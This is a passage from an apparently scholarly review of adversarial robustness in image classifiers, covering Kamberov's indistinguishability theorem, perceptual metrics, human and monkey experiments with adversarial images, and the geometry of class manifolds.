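For images, the result depends almost entirely on which pictures a chain may pass through. If it may pass through any 8-bit picture of a given size, we can turn any such picture into any other in at most 255 steps, by moving each colour value (a whole number from 0 to 255) one level towards its target at every step. If people cannot see such steps, all these pictures form a single group, and no problem with two or more labels is well defined.

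A one-level change over a large smooth area can sometimes be visible. A longer chain avoids this problem by changing a single colour value by one level at each step. For a picture the size of those in CIFAR-10, this takes at most 783,360 steps, none of which anyone could notice. If people overlook changes of up to 8 levels across the whole picture, as the usual budget assumes, 32 steps are enough.

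The conclusion covers far more than ambiguous classes, since it applies to telling a completely black picture from a completely white one as well as to telling dogs from cats. When the inputs are all possible pixel arrays, the theorem amounts to the boundary argument for discrete inputs with a step of one level, and the perceptual definition adds very little.

Most pictures on such chains never occur. A chain from a photograph of a dog to one of a cat, for example, passes through a blend of the two. Suppose that only the CIFAR-10 training pictures count as inputs. Apart from the few that Yang and colleagues excluded, pictures with different labels are too far apart for any chain within the dataset to link them, even if people overlooked every change of up to 8 levels. The dataset's labels would then form a regular classifier.

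A natural compromise is to count every photograph that a camera could take, but this set still connects dogs to cats. A photographer can gradually shorten the exposure until a photograph of a dog is completely black, and then do the same with a cat. Every picture in both series is a real photograph, and both series end in the same black image. By Kamberov's criterion, the nearly black pictures are enough to rule out a regular classifier for dogs and cats. They would barely affect robust accuracy, because photographs that dark are rare in test sets.

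Izza and Marques-Silva object to excluding inputs for being improbable. Researchers infer the distribution of inputs from a negligible fraction of the possible ones, and an improbable input can still occur. As one alternative, they discuss excluding inputs by explicit rules, such as a rule against records that give an elderly person a young age. Their objection has some force in security, since an attacker can create pictures that would never occur otherwise.

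Even so, the attacker's freedom does not make the chain theorem apply to ordinary robust accuracy. The usual definition lets an attacker alter a natural input once, whereas a chain alters it 25 times in a row. Suppose natural dim lights run from 1 to 4, natural bright ones run from 5 to 10, and an attacker can change any light by a factor of less than 1.1. Dim lights then stay below 4.4 and bright lights stay above 4.54, so a classifier with its boundary at 4.5 labels every natural light correctly under every attack. This classifier is not regular over all lights from 1 to 10, because it gives 4.48 and 4.52 different labels, but no attack on a natural light can produce either brightness.

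Under this definition, perfect robustness is impossible only if a two-step chain links natural inputs from different classes. This is the separation condition from the section on geometry, except that it uses noticeable differences instead of distances.

### The observer and the context

Indiscriminability also depends on the viewer. *Golyadkin's Torment* cites evidence that people are better at telling apart faces of their own race or age group. Two photographs of faces can therefore be Doppelgängers for one viewer and clearly different for another, so a classifier can be irregular for the first viewer and regular for the second. Some young adults also see ultraviolet light at 315 nanometres as a shade of violet. Infrared light just above 1,040 nanometres can appear the same colour as light of about half that wavelength, so Doppelgängers can be physically very different.

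By Kamberov's definition, two images are also Doppelgängers if they differ only in a region the viewer ignores. Suppose two chest X-rays differ only by a small shadow that a hurried doctor overlooks. A classifier that labels one "tumour" and the other "healthy" is not regular for that doctor, yet it may be right about both. Requiring regularity would therefore prevent a classifier from detecting differences that its observer misses. A more attentive observer has fewer Doppelgängers, and the inputs fall into at least as many groups as before, so a problem that was not well defined can become so.

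Lights of intensity 3 and 3.1 look the same side by side. A third light of 3.35 looks the same as 3.1 but brighter than 3, so an observer can use it to infer that the first two differ. Under a strict 10% threshold, a suitable comparison light exists for every pair of different intensities between 1 and 10. If such indirect knowledge counts, no light has a Doppelgänger, every light is a group of its own, and any number of labels is possible. Williamson's definition refers to a "relevant kind" of knowledge, so anyone applying the theorem has to decide whether indirect knowledge is relevant.

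A sharp threshold is also an idealisation. People sometimes notice and sometimes miss a difference close to the limit of what they can see, so looking several times can reveal a difference that looking once does not.

### Labels for borderline inputs

Even when a chain links two classes, it is unclear whether a classifier that separates two neighbours in the middle of it makes a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how theories of vagueness disagree about borderline cases. The table applies five of these theories to a light that nobody can clearly classify as dim or not dim.

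| Theory | Status of the borderline light | Verdict on a classifier that calls it dim |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic theory | It is dim or it is not, but nobody can know which | Right or wrong, and nobody can know which |
| Supervaluationism | It is neither definitely dim nor definitely not dim | Neither true nor false |
| Degree theories | It is dim to some degree | True to some degree |
| Multiple-range theory | Several stopping places for "dim" are equally permissible | Correct on some permissible uses of the word and incorrect on others |
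| Michael Dummett's view | Observational words such as "dim" are incoherent | No coherent standard for judging it |

Williamson defends the epistemic theory, which holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. If so, in a fine enough series of lights, one light is dim and the next is not, though the two look the same. A perfectly accurate classifier would have to label them differently, which would violate regularity.

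Diana Raffman's multiple-range theory allows more leeway in where a vague word stops applying. In a series of ballerinas' ages from 60 down to 20, one competent speaker may stop using the word "old" at 33 and another at 32. Both choices are arbitrary, but neither is a mistake. A classifier whose boundary falls within the permissible range applies the word as competently as these speakers do, although it too gives different labels to neighbouring cases that hardly differ. Degree theories suggest that the fault lies in forcing a yes-or-no answer, which the section on graded labels discusses.

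Of the five views, Dummett's most strongly supports Kamberov's conclusion, because it attributes the failure to the concept itself. The other four allow some classifier to draw a line among the borderline cases without making a definite mistake about any of them.

Kamberov gives the example of two pictures of a cat that most people cannot tell apart. MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian". Tabby is a coat pattern and Persian is a breed, so a cat can be both, and the different labels may reflect an overlap between the categories more than an error by the classifier.

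Other adversarial examples are clearly errors. Turnbull and Čevora show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels as an airliner after faint noise is added. The pig is not a borderline airliner on any theory of vagueness. The label must change somewhere along a chain of pictures from a pig to an airliner, but the theorem does not imply that it changes next to a clear picture of a pig.

Kamberov suggests that the effort to build robust classifiers "may be a march towards a bridge too far". That is correct if the goal is a classifier that never gives different labels to two indistinguishable pictures, across all possible pictures. But the failures in current benchmarks mostly involve pictures whose class is still clear. In the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues, most of the attacked pictures that fooled the network still showed their original class. A network that labelled all of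 those correctly would still be subject to Kamberov's theorem, and would have to change its answer somewhere among the unclear pictures.

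## Whether giving up accuracy protects against indistinguishable inputs

Even when a problem has a regular classifier, training may not find it. Adversarial training usually gives up some clean accuracy to resist changes to the input within a norm budget. Kamberov concludes that the same trade-off fails to protect against Doppelgängers when accuracy is either very low or very high.

### Two thresholds for recall

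Suppose the correct labels form a regular classifier, so that every input belongs to the same class as all its Doppelgängers. We want to test another classifier, which makes some mistakes. Its recall for a class is the share of that class it labels correctly. For each input *x*, let *d(x)* be the set that contains *x* and its Doppelgängers, and let μ be the probability that a random input falls in a given set. The thresholds depend on the largest ratio between the probability of a class and that of a Doppelgänger set within it:

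$$k = \sup_x \frac{\mu(\text{class of } x)}{\mu(d(x))}$$

If recall is below 1/*k* in every class, every correctly labelled input has a Doppelgänger with a different label. The correctly labelled inputs in the class of *x* have a total probability below μ(class of *x*)/*k*, which is at most μ(*d(x)*). They therefore cannot include all of *d(x)*, so at least one member of *d(x)* has a wrong label. If *x* has the correct label, that member's label differs from the label of *x*.

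The second result is that if recall is above 1 − 1/*k* in every class, every mislabelled input *x* has a Doppelgänger with the correct label. This is because the mislabelled inputs in the class of *x* then have a total probability below μ(*d(x)*). Kamberov calls a classifier hypersensitive if all its mistakes are of this kind, and argues that such a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer mistakes.

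If each class has probability 0.5 and each Doppelgänger set has probability 0.05, then *k* is 10 and the thresholds are 10% and 90%. If each set instead has a probability of one in a million, *k* is 500,000 and the thresholds are 0.0002% and 99.9998%.

The lower threshold has little practical importance because guessing between two classes gives a recall of 50% in each, so a classifier with recall below 10% is much worse than guessing. Low accuracy also does not always create vulnerable inputs. For example, a classifier that swaps the two labels is always wrong, but it gives every input the same label as its Doppelgängers.

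Current image models are not accurate enough to reach the upper threshold. The best undefended classifiers score 99.50% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The threshold would be as low as 99.5% only if every picture had a Doppelgänger set with a probability of at least 0.0005, or about five pictures in a test set of 10,000. People can tell nearly any two CIFAR-10 pictures apart, so the real sets must be far smaller. Because *k* is the largest ratio, a single unusual photograph with very few Doppelgängers is enough to raise the threshold towards 100%. Image models therefore fall between the thresholds, where Kamberov accepts that a trade-off is possible.

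### High accuracy with total vulnerability

Suppose two classes each consist of ten groups, and each group has a probability of 0.05. People cannot tell members of the same group apart, but they never confuse members of different groups. As before, *k* is 10 and the upper threshold is 90%. A classifier that mislabels 1% of every group has an accuracy of 99%, yet every input has a Doppelgänger that the classifier labels differently. An attacker who makes only unnoticeable changes can therefore succeed every time.

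Kamberov proves that many such classifiers exist when indiscriminability is transitive and there are at least two groups. Undefended image networks behave similarly, in that they have high accuracy on unaltered images but almost no robustness to changes that people mostly don't notice.

The same problem shows that Kamberov's conclusion about hypersensitive classifiers is too strong. Three classifiers make different mistakes on the 20 groups:

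| Mistakes | Accuracy | Inputs with a differently labelled Doppelgänger |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of every group | 99% | 100% |
| Half of one group | 97.5% | 5% |
| All of one group | 95% | 0% |

The first two classifiers are above the upper threshold, so both are hypersensitive. The second is less accurate than the first but far less vulnerable, because its mistakes are all in one place. Above the threshold, removing every vulnerability requires removing every mistake, but a classifier can become much more robust while making more mistakes. The third classifier has a recall of exactly 90% in one class, so the theorem does not apply to it. It is regular, although it gets one group entirely wrong.

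### Trade-offs between the thresholds

Kamberov's technical report gives an example in which accuracy and protection against Doppelgängers move in opposite directions. The inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½, and the task is to separate negative numbers from the rest. As in the earlier example with positive and negative numbers, people cannot tell apart two numbers of the same sign that differ by less than 10%. A classifier that puts its boundary at a positive number *b* instead of 0 mislabels everything from 0 to *b*, but only the mislabelled numbers above *b*/1.1 have a correctly labelled Doppelgänger.

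Kamberov assumes that adversarial training moves the boundary towards 0. With the boundary at 1.5, the classifier mislabels 48.3% of inputs, and 1.0% of inputs are mislabelled and have a correctly labelled Doppelgänger. At 0.74 the figures are 35.2% and 2.3%, and at 0.1 they are 5.6% and 0.5%. Training improves accuracy throughout, but the share of inputs that are mislabelled and have a correctly labelled Doppelgänger more than doubles before it declines. The upper threshold never applies here, because the Doppelgänger sets of numbers close to 0 have almost no probability.

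Tests with slightly shifted photographs show a similar trade-off in real models. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that one fixed, unnoticeable one-pixel change fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), Shifman and Weiss simulated a slight turn of the camera by cutting a 224-by-224-pixel window out of a larger ImageNet picture and letting an attacker shift the window. A one-pixel shift removes a line of pixels at one edge and adds another at the opposite edge. Like a slight rotation, this change can be large when measured by a norm, but people hardly notice it.

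They also tested a remedy called crop selection. A fixed formula scores every smaller window inside the picture, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring window. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all these windows are still in the picture, so the same one usually scores highest. The formula does not have to find the object, and even a random filter works.

| Model | Accuracy | Label changes under a one-pixel shift | Label changes under a nine-pixel shift |
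|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 13.55% | 30.22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 5.65% | 14.35% |
| ConvNeXt-L with crop selection | 78.93% | 1.50% | 12.64% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 6.55% | 15.84% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.66% | 1.32% | 10.12% |

For DINOv2, giving up about 1.5 points of accuracy removed four-fifths of the label changes under one-pixel shifts. But ConvNeXt-L is both more accurate and more stable than ResNet-50, so accuracy and stability do not always conflict. Crop selection leaves the network unchanged, so it should not help against faint noise. One-pixel shifts are only a few of a picture's Doppelgängers, so the true share of vulnerable pictures is probably much higher than the share in the table.

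Finer distinctions make the problem worse. Shifman and Weiss used DINOv2 to find each picture's closest match among 1,300 pictures of the same class. For about 38% of pictures, a one-pixel shift could change the match.

### Conceptual entropy and the limit on an attack's success

Kamberov also proposes a measure of how mixed the labels are among an input's Doppelgängers. Let *p<sub>j</sub>(x)* be the share of *d(x)*, weighted by probability, that the classifier gives label *j*. The conceptual entropy at *x*, here in bits, is

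$$H(x) = -\sum_j p_j(x)\,\log_2 p_j(x)$$

It is 0 if all the Doppelgängers have the same label and 1 if two labels divide them equally.

Consider eight equally common pictures in a row, of which 1 to 4 show cats and 5 to 8 show dogs. People cannot tell neighbouring pictures of the same class apart, but they can tell 4 from 5. A classifier labels 1 to 3 "cat" and the rest "dog", so its only mistake is picture 4. The Doppelgänger set of picture 3 contains pictures 2, 3 and 4, and the classifier labels two of them "cat" and one "dog", which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. The entropy is 1 bit at picture 4 and 0 at the remaining six pictures.

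Kamberov calls the set of inputs that have a differently labelled Doppelgänger the region of conceptual ambiguity. As in the example of the lights, the success rate of an attack that uses only Doppelgängers can't exceed the region's probability. Here the region contains pictures 3 and 4, so the limit is 25%. An attacker reaches this limit by swapping the two pictures, although replacing 4 with 3 corrects the label. An attacker who wants only mistakes would replace 3 with 4 and leave 4 unchanged, which lowers accuracy from 87.5% to 75%.

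The size of the entropy is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. In the problem with 20 groups, the classifier with 99% accuracy has an entropy of 0.08 bits at every input, but an attack always succeeds. Entropy measures how much the labels of randomly chosen Doppelgängers vary, but an attacker needs to find only one with a different label. An input can be vulnerable even at zero entropy, if its differently labelled Doppelgängers have probability zero.

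### Training against a learned perceptual distance

Using Doppelgängers directly in adversarial training would require a person to judge every candidate alteration. Researchers have instead used a learned measure of visual difference. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between a neural network's internal activations for two pictures. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* had already used it to limit attacks that combine faint noise with small rotations and distortions, and found that networks resisted only the kinds of change they had trained on.

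Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on the worst alterations they could find within an LPIPS distance of 0.5. They tested the networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against five other kinds of attack: ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, JPEG distortion, spatial distortion and recolouring. In the table, a picture counts as correct under the five attacks only if the network classifies it correctly under every one. The last column gives accuracy under the paper's strongest attack limited by LPIPS.

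| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the five attacks | Accuracy under the LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS attacks | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training gave broader protection, even though it used none of the five attacks. However, it lowered clean accuracy by 16.5 points and gave almost no protection against the kind of attack it was meant to stop. On CIFAR-10, the version that did best under the LPIPS attack was only 9.8% accurate under that attack. Its clean accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 94.8% for an undefended network.

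Later tests were less favourable still. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attacked one of the ImageNet-100 networks with a general-purpose optimiser and succeeded on every validation picture within the same LPIPS limit of 0.5. It argues that this limit is too large, because attacks succeeded at much smaller distances for all 85 pictures it examined. That is weak evidence, because the distance at which a network fails does not show whether people can see the change.

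A learned distance can also fail to match what people see. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for faint noise that produces a large LPIPS distance. By changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 (an ℓ∞ limit of about 13 levels out of 255), they moved nearly every ImageNet-100 validation image to an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from the original. An LPIPS limit therefore excludes some nearly invisible changes that training should cover.

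They then adversarially trained the distance measure itself. Attacks limited to a distance of 0.5 on the new measure reduced the accuracy of two of Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks to between 0.0% and 4.3%. Part of the drop could come from a looser limit, since a distance of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on both measures. DreamSim, a newer measure that agrees more closely with human judgements, is also vulnerable to attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports more robust measures built from adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

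*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 defended models under nine kinds of attack, including attacks limited by LPIPS, at 20 strengths each. The defences had improved average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

Another measure depends on an alteration's direction and needs no neural network. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. They measure how far an alteration goes in each unsafe direction, as a fraction of the distance at which the label changes, and the largest fraction is the score. If the label changes after 5 units in the only unsafe direction, an alteration that moves 3 units that way and 20 units at right angles to it scores 0.6. They estimate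 the unsafe directions from training pictures with other labels. The score can be low for heavy blur that anyone would notice, so a low score indicates that an alteration preserves the class, not that it produces a Doppelgänger.

### How to measure the rate of Doppelgänger errors

Kamberov's paper contains theorems and illustrations but does not measure how often classifiers give different labels to indistinguishable pictures. The experiments above do not measure this either, because they use shifts or learned distances as substitutes for human judgement.

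Laidlaw and colleagues ran a test with people that could serve as a model. Participants saw two pictures for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether the pictures were the same or different. They called 4.1% of identical pairs "different". Across attacks, the share of altered pairs they called "different" had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance.

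The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, or five per pair. If each viewer has a 30% chance of noticing an alteration, all five will miss it about 17% of the time. Five answers are therefore too few to show that a particular pair is indistinguishable, although the study can compare whole categories of attack.

A direct experiment could start with 500 random test pictures and several classifiers trained on the same data but with different clean accuracies. For each picture and classifier, researchers would use noise, shifts, rotations, recolouring and perceptual attacks, at decreasing strengths, to search for alterations that change the label. They would then show viewers each pair of original and altered pictures about 100 times, mixed with identical pairs. A pair would count as indistinguishable if viewers called it "different" about as often as they did identical pairs, or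 roughly four times in 100. New viewers would have to confirm the result, because with so many pairs, some would pass by chance.

A classifier's rate of Doppelgänger errors would be the share of the 500 pictures for which at least one confirmed alteration changes the label. This would be a lower bound, because the search could miss some alterations, and would apply only to these viewing conditions. Comparing the rates across classifiers would show whether the less accurate ones are better protected.

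The same method could test for hypersensitivity. For each picture that a classifier mislabels, researchers would look for an indistinguishable version that it labels correctly. Undefended networks would probably have such a version for nearly every mistake, whatever their accuracy, because faint noise can steer them to almost any label. The outcome is harder to predict for adversarially trained networks. If many of their mistakes had no correctly labelled Doppelgänger, those networks would be in the range where, according to Kamberov, a trade-off is possible.

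## Human vision as the standard for a robust classifier

People who look at an attacked photograph usually still name the right object, and many researchers take this as evidence that a robust classifier can exist. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, compare this to the way the brain showed that object recognition was possible before any machine could do it. If the brain resists adversarial examples, some mechanism for doing so must exist. If the brain does not resist them, the researchers suggest that security research should perhaps aim for systems that stay safe even though some parts can be fooled.

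The argument requires three premises: people label images reliably, small alterations to an image do not change the label people give it, and a machine could compute the same function from images to labels. A person can answer differently on different days, which may seem to undermine the third premise. Dai and Gifford address this by imagining a person in a room with a monitor and a memory that returns the earlier label whenever an image reappears. The room is a classifier in the ordinary sense, and a computer that could simulate the person could replace the room. The premise does not imply that training could find such a program.

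Most of the dispute is about the second premise. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to people too, so if the premise is true, photographs must violate the theorem's assumption.

Elsayed and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, under which the correct label for an altered picture is the original picture's label. They do this because people could never be wrong if their own answers about the altered picture counted as correct.

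### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, then flashed random black-and-white patterns to cut short the brain's processing. Participants pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers had computed the adversarial alterations to the photographs on ten networks at once, because an alteration that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also gave each network a first layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The alterations were visible because they changed colour values by up to 32 levels out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet.

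A visible alteration might cause errors simply by lowering the picture's quality. To control for this, the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer matched the picture. Most participants did worse with the upright version: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and participant numbers, and an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points.

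In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the attacker had targeted more than half the time, so the alterations carried some information about that class. The bias was statistically significant only when people answered quickly.

The same pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain, which the ten networks lacked, may make people more robust when they have time to use them. Or people may remain just as vulnerable, but to alterations that an attacker cannot find using these networks.

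### Pictures viewed without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and reduced the alterations to between 2 and 16 levels, a range that includes the usual benchmark budgets. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one version of an omelette photograph was altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. A preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain the results, because answers to the two questions differed for the same pair.

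At 2 levels, people chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the alterations chose that version 85.3% of the time. The human bias was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the alteration.

This is an effect on a comparison, which is much easier to influence than a label. When people had to classify single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. Larger alterations still had some effect on labels. In an untimed test with cats and dogs at 32 levels, people mislabelled 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of those with the alteration turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this difference may come from alterations hiding important parts of the animal.

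Researchers also disagree about whether people can guess a network's wrong answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. Neither result matters much for robustness, since someone can guess that a machine will label a picture of static as a cheetah without seeing a cheetah in it.

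### Larger alterations that change what people report

The strongest effects on people come from alterations computed on adversarially trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people pictures altered this way for 200 milliseconds each, without the patterns that interrupt processing. Participants chose among nine categories of animal. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Alterations of the same size computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal had almost none either. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

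Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo call an ℓ2 budget of 30 small because random noise of that size does not affect people's answers and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. It is still large by the standards of robustness research. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of their pictures, changes each value by about 20/255. The usual ImageNet budget lets each value change by at most 4/255, which keeps the ℓ2 norm below 6.1.

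At this size, the alterations may change an image's correct label. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a demonstration by Tramèr and colleagues that a budget above 20 is enough to paste a new object into a picture, without using a model of vision. The experiment with nine categories shows that human categories lie closer together than distances between photographs suggest, which fits what Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The experiment does not settle whether people are vulnerable at the budgets used in benchmarks.

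### Attacks without access to the brain

An attacker with a network's weights can compute the gradient of its answers with respect to the pixels, but nobody can do this for a person. Estimating the gradient from a person's answers alone would take about one extra presentation for each of the 150,528 colour values, and changing one value slightly would have no measurable effect on the answer. Experimenters therefore compute alterations on networks and hope that they transfer to people.

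The resulting failure rates are lower bounds on human vulnerability. When neither people nor networks face an attacker with full knowledge, people do better, as in the comparison of 52% and 85.3% above. In another comparison, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that alterations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted an adversarially trained network. But that network had the same design as the one used to compute the alterations, which gave the attack an advantage against it.

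Experiments on monkeys show how much an attacker can gain from better access to neural responses. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area important for recognising objects. Each day they used a network model of these sites to design alterations to pictures, measured the responses and retrained the model on them. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest alterations grew 2.7-fold. These alterations had an ℓ2 norm of 1, a smaller change than turning a single black pixel white. People asked whether a picture had been altered were right 51% of the time, close to chance.

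By the end, the recorded sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained ones. An alteration of about 2.5 could make a site respond as strongly to the kind of picture that usually excites it least as to the kind that excites it most. Guo and colleagues find this puzzling because perception seems robust although the neurons behind it are not. Either perception is less robust than it seems, or later processing corrects the errors, for example by combining many neurons.

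Control over neurons has since become more precise. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) made nearly imperceptible alterations to pictures to raise the activity of chosen sites in three monkeys while mostly leaving neighbouring sites unaffected. One site produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second for unaltered pictures and 514 on average for altered ones. The effects were generally smaller than the model had predicted, so even here the model was an imperfect copy of the target. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) tested models of human brain scans with alterations too faint to detect, but notes that the effect of these alterations on the brain itself is unknown.

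None of these neural experiments measured whether the altered pictures changed the animal's choice of category. The second premise therefore holds reasonably well for photographs of ordinary size against attacks that are possible today. It is weaker for tiny pictures, because about 7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures in the human test by Bartoldson and colleagues no longer showed their original class. Nobody has tested the premise against an attacker with full knowledge of the brain.

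That gap also matters for the third premise, because attackers could inspect a program that computed the same function as a person in ways they cannot inspect a living brain. If people are robust partly because attackers lack this access, the program would be less robust in practice than the person it copies. Human vision makes it plausible that robust accuracy could rise well above current records, but it does not prove that a classifier can withstand the attacks used to test networks.

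### Whether robust networks share human categories

Alterations from adversarially trained networks affect people more, so such networks might be converging on human categories. Reznik and colleagues tested this in 2026 with pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. An optimiser adjusted the input of an image generator until one classifier confidently labelled the picture, say, "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 pictures, with ten answers for each.

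The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four classifiers predicted it 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers compared on each picture always disagreed, so a person's answer could match only one of them, and the four had to average about 50%. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the rest, but none did.

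A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The optimiser had searched for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. Even so, people mostly agreed about what these pictures showed, and the classifiers often disagreed with them.

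Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. To make one for a network, they recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of processing, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. The network gave the resulting image the same label as the photograph.

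About 20 people in each experiment sorted these pictures into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. They did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages of ordinary networks, and many of these pictures looked like noise. The result was the same for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture. Other networks usually failed to recognise the pictures too. Much of what each network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

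Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, two versions of AlexNet, an older network, were equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

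A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers. Robustness requires it to give the label "cat" to every picture that people cannot distinguish from a photograph of a cat. Recognisable metamers require roughly the converse, that pictures the network treats as equivalent to that photograph also look like cats to people. A network could meet the first requirement and still label an enormous number of noise pictures "cat", as long as none of them lies close to a photograph of something else.

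### The pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that these surplus pictures are the origin of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

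$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

Each sample from this set starts as a new picture of uniform random noise. A version of PGD without a perturbation budget then raises the probability of class *c* step by step, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until that probability exceeds 0.9.

They then estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ<sub>*j*</sub> is the variance of the samples along the *j*th principal direction, it is

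$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, the first estimate is 10. The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. In one dimension the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% farther. This method underestimates the dimension when samples are scarce, so the values for networks are lower bounds.

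| Set of pictures | Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 0% | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | over 70% | about 250 | about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | | about 20 | |
| Standard ImageNet network | 0% | over 130,000 of 150,528 | |

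Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have sets with fewer dimensions, although their training did not aim to reduce dimension. Sets with fewer dimensions were also farther from the starting noise. The squared distance rose from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions. Networks from seven robust ImageNet studies showed the same trend. Most samples looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, a few classes with especially low dimensions produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

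Salvatore and colleagues found similar dimensions in CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text. They sampled pictures with a score of at least 0.6. The dimension was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". But real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against a simple description, so these samples lie far outside CLIP's normal range.

### Correlation and cause

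The explanation is geometric. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every picture, so a small alteration can reach it. Salvatore and colleagues derive this for a simplified case, where the set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and a root-mean-square radius *R*. The expected squared distance from a random picture is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2$$

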